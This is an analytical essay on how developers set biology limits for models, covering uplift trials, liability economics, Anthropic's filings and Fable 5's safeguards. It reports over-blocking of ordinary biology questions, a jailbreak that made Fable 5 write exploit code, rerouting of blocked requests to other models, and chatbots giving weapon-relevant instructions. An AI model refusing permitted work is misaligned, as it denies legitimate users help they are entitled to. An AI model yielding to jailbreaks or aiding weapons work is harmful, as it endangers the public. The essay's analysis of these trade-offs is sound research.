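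A test of hazardous knowledge measures whether a model can answer well-posed questions. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice a wrong answer, so a high score can overstate how much the model would help them. Test scores can also understate the danger, because a model that works for hours with scientific software may be able to do things that no such test covers.

Uplift trials measure how much a model helps people with a task. In one, Anthropic gave volunteers up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans, and the volunteers with Claude 4 models scored much higher and made far fewer critical errors. A similar experiment in 2023 had found no significant difference, and Anthropic attributes the change to better models. Anthropic has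 since tested PhD-level biologists on written tasks of this kind. Those with models scored 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, though even the best plans were not fully viable.

A written plan is easier to grade than an attack, but grading it doesn't test access to materials, persistence or manual skill. A plan with fewer mistakes might still fail at the first step in a laboratory. On the other hand, a determined group would spend far more than two days.

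### A trial in a laboratory

In 2024, Anthropic ran a pilot in a real laboratory and saw no sign of uplift. The pilot had only eight participants, the procedures were basic, and everyone did surprisingly well, including those without Claude.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report a much larger trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in an equipped laboratory in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which materials to choose. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped pay for the trial but had no authority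 over its design.

The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a type of virus that gene therapies use. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used a model.

Four of the 77 people with access to models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, the data are compatible with models either more than doubling the success rate or cutting it to a quarter.

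Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group would succeed, but the work proved much harder than that. As a result, if models had raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, which doubles the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

The team also pooled all five tasks in an analysis it had not planned in advance, and estimated that access to models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes a lower success rate, no change and a doubling, so the trial doesn't show that models help or that they are harmless. It does make a tenfold increase very unlikely for these people and these models.

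Other results suggest that the models helped modestly. The group with models succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner and did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But the models often gave wrong answers about assembling DNA, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

These results are a poor guide to the risk in late 2026. The models are more than a year old, and newer ones may not make the same mistakes with DNA. The participants had four hours of training in using models, and 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture to a model. A trained biologist would ask better questions and recognise bad advice. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate. But in some ways the work was easier than it would be for a real attacker, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the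 work into separate tasks. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with this year's models, or one with experienced biologists.

### What developers conclude about their own models

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said it was no longer certain that blocking a narrow set of questions about biological weapons was enough, partly because well-resourced malicious groups might seek its models' help with very risky research. In August, Anthropic said its assessments showed that Fable 5 "could provide significant uplift" to a malicious actor.

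The launch announcement describes a test in which models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. The virus was a simple one used to deliver gene therapies, and the company Dyno Therapeutics had developed the candidates. The results were unpublished, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. Mythos-class models, which include Fable 5, beat specialised protein models without task-specific training. Anthropic notes that shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting.

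This is good evidence that the model has a real research skill. It is much weaker evidence that the model would help a team build weapons, because the test didn't compare how far a skilled team gets with the model and without it. The same skill would also help people who design gene therapies, so the test is a reason to raise *B* as well as *H*, and not necessarily a reason to lower the cut-off.

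The trial with novices can't show whether Anthropic is right, because a state laboratory has different needs. Its staff already know how to grow cells, but help with design might save them months. To show that such groups exist, Anthropic cites the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, which says that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. The assessment supports the claim that some groups would want the help, but not any estimate of how much they would get.

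Anthropic also made the assessment itself, and it has commercial reasons both to overstate and to understate the danger. Warning that a model is dangerously capable advertises the model's power and justifies selling fuller access only to vetted customers, but it also obliges Anthropic to turn away biologists who would pay for the standard product.

OpenAI's assessments are no easier for outsiders to judge. The Decoder, summarising the Wall Street Journal's investigation, says that in summer 2025 OpenAI internally flagged GPT-5 as high-risk because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. Employees kept finding problematic answers after the release, yet OpenAI lowered the rating that autumn. The summary gives no reason for the change. New tests may have justified it, or commercial pressure may have influenced it.

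### Alarming transcripts

Executives and officials are more likely to remember a demonstration than an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), which carries a New York Times investigation, describes a demonstration by the biologist Kevin Esvelt. In 2023, he asked ChatGPT to help him assemble a pathogen that could cause mass death, and it gave accurate instructions. He put the unassembled biological pieces in test tubes, and a colleague took them to a White House meeting.

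Expert review of transcripts can overstate the danger. Experts judge whether the text is correct, and they can fill gaps that would stop a novice. The transcripts that reach newspapers are also usually the worst ones. Even when instructions are correct, the reader still has to carry them out. In Hong's trial, which provided a laboratory, about one person in seventeen finished the core tasks.

A review can also understate the danger, because the expert sees one conversation, while a determined user can return with new questions for months. A short hint that looks trivial could greatly help someone with training. Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* reports that some specialists thought chatbots could be especially dangerous in the hands of trained scientists.

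According to GNET, a research network that studies extremism and technology, the developers responded that many of the tests used older models, that newer models would refuse some of the most serious prompts, and that the examples did not "meaningfully increase" an untrained person's ability to cause harm. Hong's results are consistent with the last claim but don't establish it. That claim also concerns only untrained people, while Anthropic's warning is about well-resourced groups.

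Experts in general may overestimate the risk. Before Hong's trial, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would complete the core tasks. They overestimated both figures and expected a much larger effect than the trial found. This is a reason for caution about a survey reported in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026). The Institute for Security and Technology asked more than 100 national security experts, many of whom have presumably read the same transcripts as everyone else, and 70% said that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years.

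### Hundreds of suspicious users

Monitoring shows what people ask. Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, describes the Wall Street Journal's report on these users. ChatGPT explained some of the steps at a level that a high school student could follow. Experts who later read the exchanges judged some of them "deadly accurate", and OpenAI didn't notify the authorities.

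Even the period is unclear, since Pearl places the requests in summer 2025, while The Decoder says they came in from that summer onwards. Pearl also notes that the Journal doesn't fully explain how the requests were detected. If OpenAI searched harder in some months than in others, the count would vary with its effort even if the number of dangerous users stayed the same.

The count also lacks a denominator. The rule for answering requests depends on the odds that someone who sends a particular kind of question is malicious, and those odds depend on how many harmless people send it too. Suppose the count is 500 users. If 50,000 other people asked a similar question for coursework, for a crime novel, or because a child had swallowed something, the odds are 1 to 100, but if five million did, they are 1 to 10,000.

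Those odds assume that all 500 meant harm. If only five did, the odds fall about a hundredfold, to roughly 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million. Malicious users OpenAI failed to detect would raise the odds.

The only hint about intent is that OpenAI referred none of these requests to the police. It told the Journal that it refers requests it considers credible, real-world dangers, so its staff presumably judged that none of these met that standard. They may have been right, but they had little to go on except the conversations, and a company has reasons not to report its customers.

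OpenAI says most of the requests were about poisons. A poisoner might kill one person or a family, while an epidemic could kill millions, so *H* is far smaller for a typical poison question. A combined total for both kinds of request is therefore little help in setting a limit on either.

Cataloguing such reports can make them look like evidence of harm. The OECD entry *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* classifies the ChatGPT exchanges as an "incident" rather than a hazard. The AI-written explanation treats the instructions themselves as a direct or indirect cause of injury. The entry names no attack or victim, and the site warns that its contents aren't the OECD's official views. A count of the catalogue's incidents would still include this entry as one involving biological weapons.

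### Anthropic's biology cases

Anthropic published more detail about its own suspicious users in September 2026. It searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions in adversarial states and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Anthropic describes most of them as ordinary civilian science and says that some had notable dual-use potential, but it doesn't say how many.

This count is more useful than the ChatGPT figure because it covers a stated period and a defined group of users. But Anthropic chose those users because it was already suspicious of them, so the results provide almost no information about a typical biologist with a subscription.

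The company also described five cases in which its models assisted, or might have assisted, work that could support biological weapons:

| Research | What the safeguards did | What Anthropic found |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the chikungunya virus new or stronger properties | Blocked the request for help with a grant application | The research continued, and the platform behind it sent sensitive questions to other companies' models |
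| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Confined the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models | Thousands of messages over several weeks, with limited uplift that was mostly clerical |
| How the family of viruses that includes smallpox evades the immune system | Allowed it, because the work focused on weakening the virus | Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour |
| A collection of venom molecules, with new painkillers among its aims | Largely allowed it, by design | A state-supported programme whose results could also lead to harmful compounds |
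| Redesigning toxins for a national programme | Largely allowed it, by design | The researcher asked Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague |

In the chikungunya case, the block worked, but it may not have averted any harm. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, and the platform's operator was back within days. Claude later helped edit some of the research outputs. The safeguards may have slowed the work or made it worse, but nobody outside the project can say by how much. The bird flu case is better evidence of a benefit, because Anthropic could compare the help the researcher got from weak models with what its stronger ones can do. It concluded that the weak models gave substantially less uplift. But this benefit counts as averted harm only if the research would have led to harm.

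Anthropic doesn't claim that the five users it caught would have caused harm. They are working scientists, and the company says it isn't asserting that they intended any. In Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, says that nobody announces a plan to kill everyone as a comic-book villain would. All five hid their locations, which looks suspicious, but a scientist with entirely peaceful aims would have had to do the same, because Anthropic doesn't offer its service in their countries.

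Asking the researchers might not settle the question either. Anthropic points to Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of scientists, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive research. In a programme like that, an investigator could know exactly what a user believed about their work and still be wrong about its purpose.

None of the five cases involved Fable or Mythos models. Their stricter safeguards may have driven dangerous users away, which would mean the safeguards prevented some misuse. Perhaps few such users tried these models. Or Anthropic may have failed to notice those who got through, which would mean the safeguards were too loose.

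### How *H* can reverse the verdict

The harm from misuse is poorly measured but vividly illustrated, and both sides can use this in their arguments. People who think developers restrict too much can say that officials have seen the test tubes, while the one large laboratory trial found no clear effect. People who think developers restrict too little can reply that a safety team has no figure for the attacks it prevented. But vivid stories and missing figures can't establish whether a particular limit is too strict.

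The interval from Hong's trial is enough to show why. Suppose, with otherwise invented numbers, that a developer must decide whether to help people with whole laboratory projects, and that its help is worth $2,000 to a legitimate user. Without a model, a malicious novice has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $10 billion harm, so the expected harm is $10 million. *H* counts only the harm the model adds. If the model multiplies the novice's chance by 1.42, it adds 42% of $10 million, or $4.2 million. The developer refuses to help once the odds of malice reach about 1 in 2,100.

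| Effect on the novice's chance of success | *H* | Best cut-off | The developer's limit of 1 in 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplied by 0.74 | Below zero | None, since the model hinders attackers | Too strict |
| Multiplied by 1.42 | $4.2 million | 1 in 2,100 | Too strict |
| Multiplied by 2.62 | $16.2 million | 1 in 8,100 | Too lax |

The developer behaves identically in every row, so someone who inferred a bias from its limit would really be guessing at *H*.

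A person who relied entirely on the trial would use a multiplier near 1.42 and conclude that the limit is too strict. A little doubt about newer models can reverse that conclusion, because the best rule depends on the average of the possible values of *H*. If there is a one-in-five chance that today's models multiply a novice's chance by six, and the figure is otherwise still 1.42, the average *H* is about $13.4 million and the best cut-off is about 1 in 6,700, so the same limit is too lax.

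Skilled groups could matter even more. Suppose a well-equipped laboratory already has a 10% chance of producing something that does $10 billion of damage, and a model raises that chance to 11%. The extra percentage point makes *H* $100 million and the best cut-off 1 in 50,000. A trial with 153 people would almost certainly miss an increase that small.

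## How much of a catastrophe's cost would reach the developer

The view that developers restrict too little depends heavily on the claim that people unconnected to the developer would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe. The developer's own losses would depend on how courts, insurers, governments, customers and its staff responded, and only some of them would impose greater losses for a larger disaster.

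### A company can't pay more than it owns

In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell explained why the threat of being sued gives a company too little reason to take care or buy insurance if it might cause more harm than its assets could cover. Such a company is *judgment-proof* to the extent that it couldn't pay what a court ordered. It loses the same amount whether the harm slightly exceeds its assets or exceeds them a hundredfold.

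Suppose a company owns $100 billion and could cause two kinds of accident. One would do $1 billion of damage, and the other would do $1 trillion, ten times what the company owns. Assume for now that victims always win in court.

| | Chance each year | Damage | Company pays | Yearly value to everyone of halving the chance | Yearly value to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller accident | 1 in 100 | $1 billion | $1 billion | $5 million | $5 million |
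| Catastrophe | 1 in 10,000 | $1 trillion | $100 billion | $50 million | $5 million |

A safeguard that halved the chance of the catastrophe for $20 million a year would be a bargain for the public, but the company would lose a net $15 million a year by buying it. The company would also value the two safeguards equally, although one does ten times as much good as the other.

A company whose assets *A* are smaller than the damage *D* would bear, on average, a share *c* × *A*/*D* of the damage through the courts, where *c* is the chance that victims win. If that chance is one in five, the company in the table bears 2% of the catastrophe's cost, the same share as the two developers in the earlier example.

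The largest developers have substantial assets. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments on 30 June 2026. It could pay for the damage from the $10 billion attack used in earlier examples, so the judgment-proof problem doesn't arise until the damage is much larger. Victims of a larger disaster would have to compete with other creditors, including cloud companies to which Anthropic has promised about $450 billion over the next seven to ten years.

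The owners, however, are deterred by what they themselves could lose, which is the whole value of the company. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* gives estimates of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion for Anthropic's value when it sells shares to the public. After a disaster, much of that value might be lost to the owners without going to any victim. Anthropic's owners therefore have more than ten times the company's cash at stake. An epidemic like COVID-19 could still do far more damage than the owners could lose.

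### Proving that the model made the difference

Victims also have to show that the model helped cause the attack. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) points out that it can be hard to prove that AI was involved at all, for instance in a cyberattack.

Victims who prove that a model was involved in an attack may still recover nothing, because civil courts usually ask whether the harm would more likely than not have been avoided without the defendant's conduct. Suppose models multiplied attackers' success rate by 1.42, as Hong and colleagues' trial estimated for novices' laboratory tasks. Of every 142 successful attacks by people using a model, 100 would have succeeded anyway. Only the other 42, about 30%, would have failed without the model, so victims who relied on this statistic would lose every case. If the multiplier were 2.62, the top of the trial's range, that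 share would be 62% and the victims would always win. The developer's liability would jump from nothing to the full damage once the model more than doubled the chance of success.

A real case would probably depend on better evidence, such as a transcript in which the model corrects a mistake that would have ruined the attack. That transcript might no longer exist. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it introduced a requirement to keep customers' data for 30 days, but an attack could come a year after the conversation. Courts are also often reluctant to blame a seller for a customer's deliberate crime.

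Another reason ordinary liability doesn't make developers careful enough is that safety research also helps their competitors, according to a blog post from LawAI, a legal research institute. If a company spends $10 million on a better classifier and publishes the method, its rivals get much of the benefit without paying for the research.

### What insurers will cover

Insurance could solve part of Shavell's problem. If the law required a developer to carry $1 trillion of insurance, the insurer would charge more when the safeguards were poor, and the developer would pay for the risk every year instead of only after a disaster.

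Developers have nothing close to that. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* cites an October 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had secured only about $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks. That would cover 3% of the damage from a $10 billion attack. OpenAI was also considering setting aside some of its investors' money to cover lawsuits. Doing so would leave the company's total assets unchanged, so it wouldn't raise the limit on what victims could collect.

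Insurers struggle to price AI risk because they can't see what they are insuring. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that they don't know which models their customers run or whether the promised controls exist. So they can't charge careless customers more, and fully covered customers have less reason to be careful. Restricting access to a model can make this worse. Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) reports a warning from the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re that insurers can't assess a model such as Mythos if only selected partners may use it. A developer that limits access for safety may therefore find it harder to insure against the remaining risk.

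Owners who expected the government to rescue their company after a catastrophe would have even less incentive to prevent one, because they wouldn't expect to lose everything. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers whether the frontier AI industry is too big to fail.

### An economic model of release

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) models a developer that would release products too readily even if it could pay for any disaster. The developer sells AI to many identical households. Each household that uses the product gets a private benefit but imposes a small harm on every household in the country. The developer bears only as much of that harm as a single household does.

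Suppose a product is worth $200 to each user, and each user adds a tenth of a cent of expected harm to every one of a million households. Each user then causes $1,000 of expected harm, which is more than the $200 benefit, so nobody should release the product. But the developer can charge each user $200 and bears only a tenth of a cent of the harm per user, so it releases the product to everyone.

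Guerreiro and colleagues assume that developers are more optimistic than everyone else, and show that making them pay for whatever damage occurs is then not enough to prevent releases that are too risky. Say the public thinks a release has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 billion of damage, while the developer thinks the chance is 1 in 10,000. The expected damage is $1 million by the public's estimate but only $100,000 by the developer's. A developer expecting $500,000 in profit before damages would go ahead, although the public would want it to stop. A regulator can't easily correct this with a tax in advance, because it doesn't know the developer's private estimate.

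Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage approval process. The regulator first either allows release or requires a test of a size it sets, then uses the results to decide whether the product may stay on the market. This suits harms that a test can reveal. A trial with 100,000 users would probably include no poisoner, but testing in their model also includes work by expert testers, who might find the weakness a poisoner would use.

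The model also assumes much of what someone arguing for the under-restriction view would have to prove. Its developer charges each user the full value of the product, so it captures the whole benefit, and no patients or other outsiders gain from anyone's use. In terms of the weights, *b* is 1 and *h* is close to zero. The assumption about optimism is also unproven. A developer that feared a disaster ten times more than the public did would still release the $200 product, because it would count one cent of harm instead of a tenth of a cent. But if half the benefit went to outsiders and customers punished developers for accidents, the answer could change.

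### Charging for the disaster that didn't happen

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a way to make developers pay for risking a catastrophe that would bankrupt them. Because courts couldn't collect the damages after such a catastrophe, Weil wants them to add punitive damages after smaller accidents that reveal the same danger. These would be based on the *uninsurable risk* that the developer took, meaning the risk of harm too large for anyone to pay for.

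The company in the earlier example owns $100 billion and has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. It could not pay $900 billion of that damage, so $90 million of the expected harm would go unpaid. Suppose the weakness that could cause the catastrophe also has a 1-in-100 chance of causing a $100 million accident. If a court would add $9 billion to the damages for that accident, the company's expected payments would rise by $90 million. They would then equal the total expected harm, and the company would never have to pay more than it owns.

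The calculation depends on the 1-in-10,000 chance, which a court would have to estimate from the testimony of experts who disagree by factors of thousands. The extra damages in this example are also 90 times the actual harm, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the harm would be constitutional. In biology, there may also be no injured person to bring a lawsuit if the police arrest someone who has used a model to plan an epidemic.

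Weil's proposal would deliberately make small accidents very expensive for developers. They would then take the right amount of care about catastrophes if courts estimated the risk of catastrophe well. But if frightened juries estimated that risk ten times too high, developers would restrict too much, as Sunstein's work on fear predicts.

### What legislators have proposed

Recent laws and bills mostly don't make developers pay in proportion to the damage. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, follow them and report serious incidents. It defines a catastrophe as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, a thousandth of that property threshold, and developers are fined for breaching the law's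 requirements rather than for the damage. Victims can still sue under ordinary law.

A 2025 bill in Rhode Island proposed making developers liable for some injuries to people who weren't using the model, even if the developer had taken reasonable care. The same year, the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive that would have made it easier for victims to prove that an AI system had caused their loss.

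An Illinois bill from 2026, SB 3444, would shield developers from liability for harms such as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, provided that they had published safety reports and hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Wired reported in April 2026 that OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. OpenAI's support suggests that existing law does put some of the cost on developers, since a company has little reason to seek protection from lawsuits it could never lose. The bill would remove that cost for events so large that bankruptcy already limits how much a developer would pay.

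### What Anthropic told investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must describe the risks to buyers. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, is therefore an unusually direct account of which harms a developer thinks could affect its shareholders.

CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic tells investors victims might sue it over harm caused by its models. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* quotes the company's warning that "our contractual protections and insurance may be insufficient". In the filing, Anthropic also doubts that any insurer, or perhaps even all insurers together, could cover a catastrophe. National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports that Anthropic may be unable to buy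 some AI insurance on reasonable terms, leaving it with "potentially significant uninsured losses". These statements support the judgment-proof argument, since Anthropic concedes in them that the losses could exceed the funds anyone has arranged to cover them.

Other passages describe costs that Anthropic could face without being sued. It might have to withdraw, retrain or modify a model after release "at significant expense". NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and can't guarantee that it will identify every capability it should restrict.

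Anthropic also warns investors that a serious incident involving any frontier AI, even one at another company, could bring public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. This gives developers a reason to care about the whole industry's safety, but a weaker one than it appears. If an accident at one of five similar developers cost each of them $50 billion, the developer responsible would bear only a fifth of the industry's loss.

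A prospectus is weak evidence of how a company behaves. Companies often list many remote dangers, partly so that shareholders can't later complain that they weren't warned. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the filing covers how AI could harm shareholders but not how it could harm everyone else. He also points to its warning that Anthropic's public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". Liability can thus give a company a reason not to look for dangers, since a written warning in its files would help victims prove that it knew about them.

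However, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects. An independent trust can elect most of its directors, although the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. These arrangements allow the company to give weight to harms that it would never pay for, but don't specify how much. According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, the draft filing described safety work as expensive, with unclear returns, and as competing with computing power and staff for limited funds.

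### Eighteen days without Fable 5

A developer can also incur costs before anyone is hurt. Anthropic released Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after about 18 days offline.

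The Amazon researchers' report triggered the government's directive. It described a jailbreak that led Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of its concern, and argued that the same standard would halt new releases across the industry.

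Anthropic had an interest in saying that weaker models could do the same work, but outsiders also thought the problem was minor. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, reports that dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the capability a normal feature of any model built to write secure code. But David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, said Anthropic had "refused to fix" the jailbreak.

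No public estimate isolates the revenue Anthropic lost, but its total sales over 18 days, about $2.3 billion, are a rough ceiling. Thezvi reports revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter, up 45% in three months, which implies about $11.6 billion in the second quarter, or $130 million a day. The actual loss was probably a small part of the ceiling, because customers had been using Fable 5 for only three days and could return to the Opus models. If a tenth of sales disappeared, the loss was about $230 million.

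FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) left its forecast of Anthropic's annual revenue in May 2027 unchanged at $93 billion, but lowered its pessimistic estimate of the company's value 90 days after listing from $750 billion to $627 billion. It gave the company a 10% chance of being worth less than this estimate. After the government lifted the controls, the estimate recovered to about $720 billion. These are one forecaster's judgements, and the valuations describe a bad outcome rather than the average one. But they suggest that investors worry much more about the power to switch off a company's best product than about the sales lost while it is off.

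The episode is strong evidence against the claim that developers face consequences only after a catastrophe, but it is less clear that they face them because of danger. The government was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude, and a company on better terms with it might have received a phone call instead of an order. But Anthropic wasn't the only developer affected. The German broadcaster DW reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. An analyst quoted by Roytburg expected the order to have a "chilling effect", making OpenAI hesitate before its next release.

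Anthropic trained its stricter classifier while the order was in force, after an incident not known to have harmed any strangers. This fits poorly with the under-restriction view, which predicts that developers will neglect harms to strangers.

### Customers and staff

Refusing to help can damage a developer's reputation, just as helping can. The military dispute began when Anthropic refused to let its models be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company now warns of "significant reputational harm" however the court case ends, and of customers delaying purchases or going elsewhere.

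Employees may care about harms that would never cost the company money, and they can leave. When Jan Leike resigned as a head of safety research at OpenAI in May 2024, he said publicly that the company had put new products ahead of safety. Such departures could make it costly for a company to neglect danger. Anthropic had about 5,300 staff in September 2026 and earned $6.6 million in revenue for each of them over the previous year, though that average doesn't show what losing any one person would cost. Resignations in protest also leave a company with fewer people who object.

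### Which costs keep growing

Some of these costs are capped regardless of the damage. Fines under SB 53 are limited to $1 million per violation, OpenAI's reported insurance coverage was limited to $300 million, and suspending a product can cost the developer no more than that product's sales. Losses from court damages, departing customers and a falling share price can grow with the harm, but only until the company is worth nothing. Beyond that point, only their consciences and their fear for themselves and their families can give the people in charge more reason to avoid a larger disaster.

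At the other end of the scale, a small incident can cost a developer far more than it costs the public. A fall of 1% in the value of a $1.5 trillion company is $15 billion, which is more than the entire damage from the $10 billion attack. Here is how the share borne might change with the size of the harm for such a company, using invented losses and chances of tracing the harm to its model:

| Event | Harm to everyone | Chance of tracing it | Company's loss if traced | Share borne |
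|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publicised jailbreak that does little damage | $10 million | Certain | $1.5 billion | 150 |
| Serious attack | $10 billion | 1 in 5 | $300 billion | 6 |
| Global epidemic | $10 trillion | 1 in 5 | $1.5 trillion | 0.03 |

If the company observes half the harm, as in the earlier example, and fear doesn't distort its view of that harm, *h* is 3 for the attack and 0.015 for the epidemic. With *b* at 0.1, the company would be thirty times too strict about the attack and nearly seven times too lax about the epidemic. It could therefore rush to block a harmless trick that embarrassed it in the press while spending too little to prevent the worst outcome.

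The losses in the first two rows are guesses, and investors might not react to a jailbreak at all. The last row is more reliable, because a company can't lose more than its entire value. An AI company estimated to be worth as much as $2 trillion was once worth less, and many of its future rivals will be worth less too. A start-up worth $2 billion, with an equally capable model and the same one-in-five chance of being traced, would bear about 1/25,000 of the cost of the same epidemic.

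## Which way developers moved their biology limits after release

If fear or commercial pressure distorts a developer's limits, its later changes to them may show which was stronger. Claude Fable 5 is the best case because Anthropic restricted biology very broadly at launch, explained why, and later revised the limits publicly.

Such a change can show the direction of a pressure, but not whether the old limit or the new one was right. Suppose it is best to refuse a certain request once the odds of malice reach 1 in 100,000, and two developers each make their cut-off five times more permissive. The first moves from 1 in a million to 1 in 200,000, which is still twice too strict. The second starts at the best cut-off and moves to 1 in 20,000, which is five times too lax. Customers of both would see fewer refusals and probably be equally pleased.

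### From a narrow block to a broad one

Anthropic's limits on biology were fairly narrow a year before Fable 5. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards than it had used on any earlier model. Opus 4 did so much better than its predecessor on important tests that Anthropic "could not rule out" the need for them, though it had not determined that they were necessary. It expected this first attempt to be imperfect and planned to improve it. According to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, the company wanted to "really narrowly target the most pernicious" misuses rather than block every one.

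On 9 June 2026, Fable 5 launched with what Anthropic later described as "almost all biology queries blocked". The company had become worried about well-resourced groups as well as novices, which helps to explain the broader block. A novice who wants to copy a known weapon has to ask for instructions, so a filter can look for a fairly short list of dangerous questions. But a trained team asks about protein structures and cell cultures, as any biologist does, so a developer that wants to deny the team any help has to block much of ordinary research too.

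At launch, Anthropic called its safeguards "still stricter than would be ideal" and said its priority was to release Fable safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". According to *Claude Fable 5*, the technical report Anthropic published with the model, Fable scored about the same as the older Opus 4.8 wherever the classifiers triggered. Biologists therefore got roughly the same service as before the release, while programmers and lawyers got a better one.

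### Five per cent of sessions

Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure covers all users and combines biology and chemistry with cybersecurity and attempts to copy the model's abilities, so it is a poor measure of how often the safeguards triggered for biologists.

Suppose professional biologists account for 20,000 of every million sessions, and the classifiers fire in all of theirs and in 3% of everyone else's. The classifiers would then fire in 49,400 sessions (20,000 plus 29,400), or 4.9% of the total. Anthropic could truthfully report a figure below 5% even if every biologist's session had a fallback. If half of these biologists then stopped using Fable, the overall rate would fall to 4.0% with no change in the safeguards.

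If biologists account for 5% of sessions or less, the classifiers could be firing in every one of their sessions without contradicting the average. If they account for 10%, the classifiers could be firing in at most half of them. Anthropic could have settled the question by publishing the share of biology sessions with a fallback, or the share for customers at universities and drug companies.

Benchmark averages can hide the same problem. In results Anthropic had published by mid-November 2026, a later version, Fable 5.2, scored 74.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research. Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser safeguards, scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervene. The gap of 0.7 percentage points suggests that the safeguards seldom affected the score on this test, but a virologist's work may be very different from the test's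 tasks.

### Complaints and the August revision

Some of the early blocks were plainly mistakes. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" the day after launch triggered a switch to the weaker model. The same question got a normal answer soon afterwards. The Next Web's *Access versus catastrophe* says over-blocking became a running joke and quotes one observer's quip that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made". Users also reported that harmless requests had stopped their sessions mid-task.

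Anthropic may also have lost business. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes Joseph Perla, whose company routes customers' requests to different AI models. He said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. Perla's company benefits when customers use several models, and his comment wasn't specifically about biology. Still, developers can easily count complaints like this.

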